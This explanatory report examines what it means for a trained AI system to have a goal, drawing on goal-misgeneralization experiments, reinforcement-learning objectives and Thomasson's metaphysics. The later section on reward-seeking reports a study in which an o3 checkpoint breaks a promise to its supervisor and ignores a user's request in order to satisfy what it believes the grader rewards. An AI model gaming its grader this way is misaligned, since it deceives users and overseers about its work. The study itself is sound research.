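# What it takes for a trained AI system to have a goal or an objective

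## What "goal" and "objective" can mean when said of a trained system

A trained AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a learning procedure has adjusted. Programmers write the procedure, but not the rules by which the finished system answers a question or plays a game. Engineers, lawmakers, journalists and AI safety researchers describe such systems as having goals or objectives. Whether these descriptions are ever correct, and how anyone could check them, depends on what a system has to be like to have a goal, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

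The disagreement has practical consequences. A system could have a goal that its makers would reject and still do its assigned work well because the work happens to serve that goal. Its good work would then be little evidence of what it will do when the work no longer serves the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for studying goals directly, in part because, as systems grow more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence that their aims are the ones people want.

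Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and these weights largely determine what the network outputs for a given input, such as an image or a sentence. During training, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

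Developers specify what counts as better in two main ways. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a right answer, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that the network's output moves closer to it. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward rather than a right answer, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. The algorithm uses the reward, but the network need not receive it as an input, which matters for the experiment that follows.

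### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example of an unplanned goal comes from CoinRun, a small video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen before. (In this field, "agent" means a program that acts, and does not imply that the program has a mind.) A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

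Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this layout differently in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It saw only the picture on the screen. The coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent earned 10 points for reaching it and none for anything else. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot and let the agent play without further training. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

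The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the reward did not favour learning to get the coin over learning to reach the end. The researchers call the outcome goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skill in the new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with the more familiar failure, in which an agent in a new setting does nothing sensible.

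The coin seems to have had little or no influence on where the agent went. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that moved right and sometimes jumped, choosing among these moves at random, got the coin in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's being better at staying alive. In one of their recorded levels, it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a hypothetical one that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

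Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how often the agents went for the coin in tests, and larger shares helped more. The reward rule was the same throughout, but in the new levels running right and getting the coin led to different rewards. Armstrong and colleagues instead got the missing information from a person. Their proprietary method generated two candidate rewards that both fitted the training levels, and a person then chose between two pictures. After further training with the chosen candidate as its reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

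"Move right" is a guess about what the original agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the tall wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight on every time, which favours "move right". However, their training method uses two linked components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall and fell beyond it, while the actor kept going. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. Anyone who says that the trained network had a goal therefore needs to specify which component they mean.

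CoinRun is an old, small experiment, and its result could have been specific to one game. Brown and Young (2026) ran a broader test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent in mazes that held two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 attempts at each pair. The agents had never faced a choice between objects in training, so wandering at random would have been consistent with everything their training had rewarded, but they mostly did not do this. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the held-back pairs. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features that had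 been rewarded only in the first.

Nobody chose the details of these preferences. Shape usually counted for more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but colour counted for more in an earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of stages, so these preferences may not carry over to other designs. Still, the evidence supports a stronger conclusion than the CoinRun result alone does, namely that agents can have consistent preferences among outcomes that their training never compared.

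### Four things that people call a goal

The "goal" of the CoinRun agent can mean at least four different things, and arguments about AI goals go wrong when a writer switches from one meaning to another.

One meaning is the training objective, the quantity that the learning procedure adjusts the weights to improve. In CoinRun, this was the reward for reaching the coin. The objective belongs to the training procedure, so deleting the training code after training would not change how the agent plays. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that in reinforcement learning generally, the reward function represents a goal, but the resulting agent may not adopt it.

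The intended purpose is what the makers or providers mean the system to be used for. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", a natural shorthand that conflates the reward with the makers' purpose. They wanted their agent to demonstrate a failure, and an agent that went back for the moved coin would have spoiled the experiment, so in this case the reward they wrote deliberately conflicted with their purpose. Usually the gap is an accident. Bengio and colleagues define goal misspecification as occurring when the objective that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for what they want. Makers also state their purposes in ordinary prose. Anthropic, in the document it published alongside its model Claude Opus 5, writes that the later stages of training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a text called Claude's constitution.

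An instructed goal is a task that a user or operator gives the finished system in words. The CoinRun agent had none, because it couldn't receive words. A language model gets one with almost every request, but its behaviour can depart from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about simple sums, each containing two unknown quantities that the model had to ask the user for. The instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Given 6 + 2, which had no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" The instructed goal was clear enough, but the model's behaviour fitted a different goal, roughly "ask the user something, then answer", which it had picked up from the sample dialogues without any change to its weights.

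The remaining sense is the learned goal, an outcome that the trained system itself supposedly pursues as a result of its training. In CoinRun, the candidate is "move right". Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if, in the setting at hand, it performs the corresponding task well. They do not require the system to represent the goal or desire it, and they accept that several goals may fit at once. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's behaviour during training was equally consistent with getting the coin and with reaching the end, and researchers distinguished the two by moving the coin. Some readers will think that this is all "goal" could sensibly mean for a program, others that it leaves out everything important. Researchers can also be ambivalent about the vocabulary. Armstrong and colleagues describe their agent as "too afraid to go near the monsters"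 and add in a footnote, "Please pardon the anthropomorphisation."

### How a current language model is trained

The CoinRun agent went through one round of training with one reward, whereas the language models behind today's chatbots go through several rounds, each with its own training objective.

The first is pre-training, in which the network is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The right answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this gives the model broad knowledge of the world but does not ensure that it follows a user's instructions in conversation. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses.

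Developers next adapt the base model by supervised learning on sample requests paired with good responses, then tune it on judgements of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model writes several responses to the same request and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier version of itself. The training objective at this stage is a network's prediction of human approval rather than the approval itself. Replacing the human judges with another AI model lets developers collect far more judgements but risks passing on that model's biases.

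A further round uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs. In its published account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributes its models' ability to reason to reinforcement learning. The rounds do not always happen in order, because developers typically alternate between tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications.

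So a claim like "the model's objective is to predict the next word" is true of only one stage of training. There is also reason not to infer a finished system's goal from its final training objective. In Brown and Young's mazes, preferences from an earlier stage survived a later one that did not reward them, though a maze with two objects is far simpler than a language model.

### What would settle a claim about a learned goal

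A reader can check a claim about a training objective by reading the training code, a claim about an intended purpose by consulting the makers or their documents, and a claim about an instructed goal by reading the text the user typed. Companies keep some of these records secret, and intentions can be vague, but nobody writes down a learned goal. The people who trained the CoinRun agent can inspect all its weights, but they would not find the goal "move right" written there.

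*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's motives in most situations, but which drives a language model has, if any, is an open and contested question. If a model only converses, observers also cannot check what it says against what it does, because its utterances are its only actions.

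Some vocabulary from philosophy helps to state what is missing. A term's application conditions are what must be true for it to apply correctly to something. "Widow" applies to a woman whose spouse has died, which can't be established by examining her alone, however thoroughly. The philosopher Amie Thomasson bases her theory of what exists on such conditions. Terms for artifacts and terms for social kinds are particularly relevant to AI goals. An artifact, on the standard definition, is an object that someone intentionally made or modified for a purpose, such as a spoon. A social kind is one whose existence depends on people living and acting together. Money is an example, and so is a recession, which can start without anyone wanting it or even having the concept.

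If a system's goal is like the purpose of a spoon, its makers' intentions determine it, and "move right" describes a malfunction. If it is more like a recession, it can arise from what many people do without anyone setting it. Or the conditions for having a goal may have nothing to do with people's intentions and depend instead on the system's behaviour, its training history, or the arrangement of its weights. Each proposal implies a different test, and under some of them the CoinRun agent never had a goal. What must be true for a trained system to have a goal its makers never gave it, and what observation would show that it does not have one?

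## Application conditions and how they settle what exists

To find out whether the CoinRun agent has a goal, we need some idea of what would count as its having one. Amie Thomasson thinks something similar is true of every question about what exists, including ones philosophers consider especially deep, such as whether there are numbers, or whether there are tables as well as the particles that make them up. On her theory, the rules for using a word determine what the world has to be like for the thing to exist, and we find out by ordinary investigation whether the world is like that. The theory is controversial, and some of the objections to it also apply in the case of goals.

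### The rules behind a noun

"Spoon" and "goal" are sortals, terms for kinds of things that people can count. In *Existence questions*, Thomasson (2008) argues that competent speakers have mastered rules for when such a term applies, called its application conditions. Speakers establish these conditions by using the word in some situations, refusing to use it in others and correcting one another. She compares these conditions to rules of grammar, which most people follow but cannot recite.

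She believes in such rules partly because attempts to name things can fail. Someone in a boat might try to name a new species of fish "baubleheads" when there is nothing below but seaweed and trash. The seaweed may well have caused the remark, but nobody would conclude that "baublehead" is a word for seaweed. The naming fails because the word was supposed to apply to a kind of creature, and there wasn't one there.

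Things of a kind K exist if and only if the term "K" refers to something, and the term refers if and only if the world meets its application conditions. So Ks exist if and only if the world meets the conditions that speakers actually associate with "K". To find out whether Ks exist, one must work out what those conditions are and then check whether they hold. Thomasson remarks that the checking is a job for scientists or investigative journalists.

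The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* illustrates the method with two utensils. "Spoon" applies to a utensil with a shallow bowl and a long handle that humans intentionally made for stirring, serving and eating food. Kitchens contain such utensils, so spoons exist. "Devil's tuning fork" applies to an implement with three cylindrical prongs at one end and two rectangular ones at the other, which devils made for tuning their instruments. Nothing meets these conditions, so devil's tuning forks don't exist. Even if a metalworker made a fork with the right prongs, it would not be a devil's tuning fork, because no devil made it. Thomasson gives makers' intentions a large role in the application conditions for artifacts generally.

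A word can be in common use even if nothing meets its conditions. People once called many women witches, but if "witch" meant a woman who had supernatural powers through a pact with the devil, none of them were witches. Likewise, we can't conclude that AI systems have goals just because people often talk about them as if they do.

Thomasson also concludes that no single test of existence covers everything. Some philosophers hold that a composite object exists only if it has causal powers beyond those of its parts, so they deny that tables exist. She replies that "table", as people use it, requires only particles that someone has intentionally arranged in a certain shape so that together they function as a table. A sceptic about AI goals might similarly argue that the CoinRun agent has no goal because its weights already cause everything it does, but the same reasoning would also rule out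 tables.

Sortals also have co-application conditions, which determine when two uses of a term refer to the same thing. Thomasson, in *What Do Easy Inferences Get Us?*, gives the example of colour. If a barn and a stable are indistinguishable in colouring, speakers may say they have the same colour, so there are two buildings and one colour. Similarly, how many goals an agent has depends on the co-application conditions for "goal".

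### Easy arguments

When people agree on the facts and dispute only whether some further thing exists, Thomasson thinks a trivial inference can often settle the dispute. Flocke and Ritchie (2022), in *No "Easy" Answers to Ontological Category Questions*, give an example of such an "easy argument": May was born on a Monday, so May's birth occurred on a Monday, so there is an event. The premise contains no noun for an event, but anyone who knows how to use the word "birth" can reach the conclusion without further inquiry. Similarly, there are eight planets, so the number of planets is eight, so there is a number. Stephen Schiffer called such steps "something from nothing" inferences. Thomasson (2020), in *Truthmakers and Easy Ontology*, claims that they answer at least some of the existence questions that philosophers dispute.

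The same kind of argument can be made about goals, although this is an application of Thomasson's method and not a claim of hers. The CoinRun agent aims to reach the right-hand end of the level, so it has reaching the end as a goal, and therefore there is a goal. Someone who accepts the premise will find it hard to reject the conclusion. It would be odd to agree that the agent aims to reach the end, but insist on finding some further item, the goal, in its weights before admitting that it has one.

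The premise that the agent aims at something is disputed, whereas everyone agrees that May was born. The argument therefore cannot show that AI systems have goals. It only replaces the question of whether a system has a goal with the question of what has to be true for it to aim at something. Defining "aims at" as "has as a goal" does not help, because nobody who doubts the conclusion would then accept the premise.

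Some speakers may also be willing to say that a heat-seeking missile aims at an aircraft but hesitate to say that it has a goal. For them, the step from the verb "aims" to the noun "goal" isn't trivial, and they need to explain what the noun adds.

Even a successful easy argument can leave open what the thing it shows to exist is like. Flocke and Ritchie point out that two philosophers can agree that there are events and still disagree about what events are. Donald Davidson took them to be particular things in their own right, while Jaegwon Kim took an event to consist of a substance, a property and a time. Similarly, two people could agree that the CoinRun agent has a goal while one thinks the goal is a pattern in its behaviour and the other thinks it is a state of the network. Thomasson accepts that easy arguments do not settle what things are like, and says she never meant them to. She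 thinks other rules for the term, including its co-application conditions, answer such questions where they have answers. Where usage is too indefinite to supply an answer, people have to decide how to use the term, and their reasons may be good or bad.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People who complain that nobody can check a claim about an AI system's goals may mean that nobody can say what would make the claim true, that no fact settles whether it is true, or that a fact settles it but no available test reveals that fact. In this report, a claim is statable if someone can put into words the conditions that would make it true, settled if some fact determines whether those conditions hold, and testable if an available test reveals that fact.

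Everyday nouns often have application conditions that are settled and testable even though people can't state them. Thomasson observes that parents teach a child the word "dog" by applying it in some situations, refusing it in others and correcting the child's attempts. Few parents could give a definition that includes every dog and excludes every wolf. But there is still a fact about whether the animal on the sofa is a dog, and people can usually tell by looking.

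Other claims can be stated but not tested. One example is the claim that there are concrete objects with no spatial, temporal or causal connection to us. The claim is clear and presumably either true or false, but no observation could tell us which. Thomasson used to hold that conceptual or empirical work can answer every well-formed question about what exists. Because of cases like this, and after a discussion with the philosopher Katherine Hawley, she limited her view to questions that can be answered at all.

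We can also state a claim that isn't settled. For example, we can say that a revised novel remains the same work if the changes are minor, but this rule doesn't specify how many words an editor could change before the result was a different novel. Thomasson suggests that if ordinary usage doesn't fix a number, there may be no precise answer to discover. In that case, studying novels more closely would not help.

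A claim about a trained system can be true or false before anyone has tested it, though it is easy to assume otherwise. The CoinRun levels with a passable end wall made it possible to test a claim about the agent's behaviour, but whether that claim was true had been largely settled since the end of training.

A test may also measure something other than what the term requires. Thomasson distinguishes a term's application conditions, which are what it takes for the term to apply, from the evidence people use to recognise that it applies. Moving the coin shows where the agent goes, but researchers can run this experiment flawlessly without having decided what having a goal requires. If it requires behaving a certain way, the experiment comes close to observing the condition itself. If it requires some state of the network, the behaviour is only evidence of that state. If it requires somebody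 to have intended the goal, the agent's route shows very little.

### Regress and missing conditions

Thomasson does not allow application conditions such as "'spoon' applies if and only if there are spoons", which is true but doesn't help anyone find out whether there are spoons. Brenner, in *Easy Ontology, Application Conditions and Infinite Regress*, argues that this restriction undermines her theory. If a term's conditions require anything of the world, they have to appeal to the existence of other things. The conditions for "corporation", for example, appeal to paperwork and fees. But "fee" is also a sortal, so its conditions must appeal to things other than fees, and so on. If the chain never ends, it is hard to see how anyone could have learned the conditions for "corporation" or could check that they all hold. If it loops back, people have to know whether there are corporations in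 order to find out whether there are any. Raab (2020), in *The Unbearable Circularity of Easy Ontology*, raises the related objection that the conditions for basic terms can only be specified circularly.

Thomasson had considered versions of this worry before Brenner developed it. She argues that any language must contain some terms that people learn from examples rather than definitions, so a term can have rules even if nobody can state them. Brenner answers that the regress concerns what has to be the case for a term to apply, whether or not anyone can state it. Thomasson also suggests that people could express some conditions without mentioning objects. For example, "it is cupping around here" might give the condition for "cup" without naming an object, just as "it is raining" names no thing that rains. Brenner finds this obscure. If the sentence guarantees that there are cups, it seems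 to be another way of saying that there are cups, and if it doesn't, it cannot give a sufficient condition.

Brenner discusses one more reply, from Thomasson's 2015 book *Ontology Made Easy*. Psychologists have found that infants apply a basic concept of an object when they perceive something bounded, cohesive and continuous through space and time. Thomasson proposes that this perceptual input supplies the concept's application conditions, which would end the chain. But perception can mislead, so an experience does not guarantee that an object is there. The proposal also fits badly with her own distinction between what makes a term apply and the evidence people use to judge that it does. The regress objection is a strong criticism of a theory that has to cover every sortal.

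In *Thomasson's defence of easy arguments*, Symonds (2023) questions whether sortals need informative conditions, meaning conditions that someone could grasp without already having the concept. Failed attempts at naming do not show that they do. Suppose a speaker tries to give the name "Orky" to an animal near the boat, but the disturbance in the water was only seaweed. The failure shows that if "Orky" refers to anything, Orky is an animal. This is only a necessary condition, and an easy argument needs a sufficient one, which guarantees that the term applies. Symonds also develops the regress into a trilemma. The chain of conditions is infinite, is circular, or ends in thoughts that involve no sortal concepts, and it is doubtful whether people have any such thoughts. Even the thought that it is raining may depend on concepts such as raindrop and sky.

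Thomasson's defence, which predates Symonds's article, works best for legal and institutional terms. She notes that if the legislature votes for a bill and the president signs it, there is a law, and that one can say this without presupposing any laws. She has also come to favour the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits, which would make application conditions some of those permissions. Symonds replies that the permission might be weaker than she needs. Seeing something with the right appearance may entitle a speaker to infer that there is probably a table, but not that there definitely is one. J. T. M. Miller has defended Thomasson by appealing to semantic holism, roughly the view that words get their meanings together, so that circularity among their application conditions is harmless. Symonds thinks this does not rescue easy arguments, because if being arranged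 "tablewise" depended on there being a table, nobody could use the arrangement to prove that there are tables.

"Goal" is more like "table" than "law", since no legislature laid down what suffices for having one. People might agree on some necessary conditions for having a goal without agreeing on any sufficient ones. The necessary conditions would still be useful, because a system that fails one doesn't have the goal. The trained agent collected the moved coin only slightly more often than a program making random moves, which is important evidence against its aiming at the coin if that aim requires the coin's position to affect where the agent goes. The same results would not establish that the agent was aiming at something else.

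### Whether concepts create their objects

A theory that infers what exists from what words mean can look like a trick. Stephen Yablo called it "hocus-pocus", and Miller (2023), in *Artifacts*, presents the objection as a dilemma. If applying a concept creates the object, the object isn't real. If the object is real and independent of the concept, analysing the concept cannot reveal that it exists.

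Thomasson answers that a word can have application conditions that do not themselves involve words. "There are eight planets" would be true whatever anyone said or thought, and since that is all it takes for the number of planets to be eight, she concludes that numbers do not depend on minds or language. "I have five dollars in my pocket" is different, because its truth does require people and their practices. People who have a concept know what would meet its conditions, but in most cases they still have to investigate whether anything does.

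Marschall, in *Easy Ontology, quantification, and realism*, finds a subtler difficulty in Thomasson's view that everything we can generalise about falls under some sortal. As Miller reports the argument, the theory can easily allow that there could still have been tables in a universe without minds, since we describe that universe with our own concepts. A harder question, named after Hamlet, is whether any objects fall under no sortal. If "sortal" means a word that people already have, Thomasson must say no, and inventing words would then add to what exists. She can avoid this by also counting concepts that nobody has yet put into words. But she also holds that the conditions for a general sortal such as "mammal" depend on those for specific ones such as "tiger". If people can give new sortals any rules they like, nothing ensures that these fall under a general sortal, but if the general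 sortal constrains the rules, then the specific sortals depend on it instead. Thomasson's reply to the conjuring charge does not address this problem, which is about how sortals relate to one another. Miller would avoid it by restricting the theory to artifacts, which everyone expects to depend on people.

The dispute about goals is over whether the application conditions mention only behaviour or also people's acceptance that a goal exists. A CoinRun agent trained by people with no word for goals would still run past the coin. If behaviour is all that a goal takes, the agent would have one whether or not anyone said so. If a goal exists only where people accept that it does, the agent would not have one. That would be a fact about goals in particular, much as money depends on people while planets do not.

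### What a word is for

Thomasson has recently turned from asking when terms apply to asking what people use them for. Her book *Rethinking Metaphysics* (April 2025) completes a trilogy with *Ontology Made Easy* and *Norms and Necessity*. *A Revolutionary Approach to Metaphysics* (2025), published by Dartmouth, her own university, describes the book as recasting metaphysics as a practical discipline. According to *Metaphysics doesn't describe the world, it allows us to change it*, metaphysical concepts arose as tools for getting things done, and philosophers would do better to improve them than to ask what deep feature of reality each one describes.

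On this approach, someone who proposes conditions for "goal" may be recommending a way to use the word rather than reporting how people already use it, and should explain what the proposed use is good for. Safety researchers mostly want to predict what a system will do in situations its training did not cover. To do that, they need a concept of a goal that picks out something that stays the same when the situation changes. Someone who wants to know whom to blame for an accident may need a different concept.

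Williamson (2026), in *Rethinking Metaphysics*, a hostile review that shares the book's title, objects that the many uses of a sentence do not replace its meaning. A person can say "It's cold outside" to get someone to close the window, but the sentence still means that it is cold outside, and it may be false. Similarly, an engineer who says that a model "wants" approval may only be trying to get a colleague to fix the reward, but it is still a fair question whether the model wants anything. Williamson adds that redesigning concepts takes knowledge, just as engineers designing a bridge need to know that it will stand. Redefining "goal" so that a system's goal counts as harmless would not change what the system does.

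Williamson also attacks the easy arguments themselves. Thomasson treats the step from "That house is red" to "That house has the property of being red" as an instance of a trivial rule. Without restrictions, the rule leads to a version of Russell's paradox, because the property of not having itself would have itself if it didn't, and wouldn't if it did. Logicians can restrict the rule to avoid the contradiction, but working out how took a great deal of effort, which is awkward for a theory on which such questions are easy. The step from "aims at the end of the level" to "has reaching the end as a goal" doesn't obviously rely on such a general rule, so this is more of a problem for Thomasson's account of properties than for goals.

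### "Goal" without the general theory

Much of this criticism doesn't affect the narrower use of application conditions. Brenner's regress is a serious problem for a theory that has to account for every sortal at once, but people arguing about the CoinRun agent don't need such a theory. They already agree that there are networks, weights, levels and moves, and they can state conditions for "aims at" in those terms without explaining what it is for a weight to exist. Their argument also doesn't depend on whether every object falls under a sortal.

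Symonds's objection matters for goals because, if people can use the word "goal" competently without knowing sufficient conditions for it, reflecting on ordinary usage may not reveal any, and each proposed condition needs its own defence. Supporters might defend a condition by showing that it fits the clear cases or that it serves the purpose for which people want the word. They must also avoid relying on the idea of a goal under another name, and say whether the condition is meant to be necessary or sufficient for having a goal.

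Two researchers could watch every recorded CoinRun level, agree about each move the agent made, and still disagree about whether it had a goal. If one thinks that reliable movement towards an outcome is enough and the other thinks that the network must also represent the outcome, more recordings of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement. Even if they looked inside the network and found no such representation, they would still have to argue about whether a goal requires one.

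## "Objective" in engineering and in law

Engineers use "objective" in a fairly exact sense, though people disagree about what a system must be like to have a goal. The objective of a training run is the quantity that the learning procedure adjusts the weights to improve, usually a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize.

### A loss and a reward, computed

A loss function takes the network's output and returns a number that is higher the worse the output is. For a language model in pre-training, the usual loss is

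$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

θ stands for the weights, N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose we score the network on two tokens, "mat" and a full stop, and it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is (0.693 + 1.386) / 2, or about 1.04. If a small change to the weights raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.46.

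In reinforcement learning, the objective is usually the expected sum of rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, r is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. E is the average over everything that depends on chance.

Suppose a game has one coin, worth 10 points, and a discount factor of 0.9. A risky policy reaches the coin at step 3 in 80% of games and falls into a pit in the rest, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9³ × 10, or 5.83, on average. A safe policy always reaches the coin, but only at step 5, so it scores 0.9⁵ × 10, or 5.90. With a discount factor of 0.8, the risky policy scores higher, 4.10 to 3.28. "The objective was to get the coin" is therefore an incomplete description, because the objective also includes the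 discount factor.

Anyone with the training code and its settings can check which objective the developers used. If the reward comes from a reward model, they also need that model's weights. A claim about which objective was used is statable, settled and testable in the terms introduced earlier, but it describes the training run rather than the trained network. The formulas score a network's predictions or a policy's results, and a network can score well without representing the score or aiming at it.

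### From "trained to maximise R" to "has the goal of R"

Many people infer that a system trained to maximise a reward R has R as its goal. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook encourages this inference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage that describes the agent as constantly trying to get more reward. That description is natural if "agent" includes the learning procedure, which keeps changing the policy towards more reward. It is less natural once training has stopped and only a network with fixed weights remains.

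The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin that had earned it every reward, shows that the inference is not always valid. CoinRun's training levels may have been unusually uniform, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that there was never much reason to expect the inference to hold in other cases either. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default.

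Turner's argument starts from how reward changes a network. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are probably about trash, cans and arm movements. The robot may later find out that the button controls its training. But training has not strengthened any computation aimed at getting the button pressed, because none was active when a reward arrived. Turner therefore sees no reason why the robot would seize the button.

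One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that selecting for something does not guarantee a system that pursues it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training favours going to the place and going to red objects as much as it favours seeking reward.

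Mathematical proofs also show that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs rely on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as the agent trying every action. An agent in the real world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

Turner later restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building a separate model of the environment. Even these methods can produce a network that tracks reward. For example, a network might be trained to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, with the rewarding lever changing from time to time. If the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input, it can learn to stay with a lever while it gives rewards and to switch after several failures. It will then follow the reward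 from lever to lever even after its weights stop changing. A network without that input can only learn a preference for one lever, and will keep pulling it after the rewards stop.

A more serious difficulty for Turner is that some systems have learned something about how people train them. Graders make mistakes, so satisfying the grader sometimes differs from doing the task. In those cases a model that infers what the grader rewards will score higher than one that just does the task, and training should favour it. Turner's point about things that accompany reward doesn't help here, because doing the task no longer goes with reward. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot with the button has to discover reward for itself. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed the effects of pre-training.

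Whether this pressure is enough to produce reward-seeking may depend on the range of training tasks. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a simple mathematical model in which a system can do each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Both methods can achieve perfect scores. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then the system tends to rely on it as the variety of tasks increases. This isn't guaranteed, even with unlimited training, because a system could in principle memorise a good action for every situation. The model leaves out a lot, including any way the specific skills might help with reasoning about reward, so it should not be treated as a forecast.

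*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking the promise.

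The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. If the late copy had cared only about finishing the task, its beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. If it had been following OpenAI's leadership, it should have broken its promise more often when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

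Reversing both preferences matters for interpreting the result because, when Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference in preliminary experiments, the models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

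This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards, at least on tasks like these. Some of the late model's choices also fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, keeping the promise meant getting the reward but leaving the task unfinished, and it rarely broke the promise. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a late copy ignores a user's request for an odd number because the grader rewards even ones. But Turner's definition requires a reliable preference, which a few tests can't establish. The invented documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, which would have discouraged promise-breaking regardless of what the grader rewarded. The results also don't show whether the model values the grader's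 approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because the researchers count both as reward-seeking.

The results also count against inferring that a system trained on R has R as its goal. The early and late copies came from the same training run, but their beliefs about the grader shifted their behaviour by 16 and 78 percentage points respectively. Knowing that OpenAI trained them for reward would not have revealed that difference. Olli Järviniemi's position in a review of Turner's essay fits this evidence. He agrees that training a system on reward doesn't by definition make it aim at reward, but he thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

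### Whether reward can express every goal

Perhaps a system's goal is always to maximise some reward, though not necessarily the one in its training code. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies something close to this. According to the hypothesis, we can treat every goal or purpose as the aim of maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) treats goals as preferences among outcomes and proves that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, which *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists by name. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Independence means that if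 A is preferred to B, A is still preferred when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no odds could compensate for them. Temporal γ-indifference means, roughly, that putting the same step before two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor.

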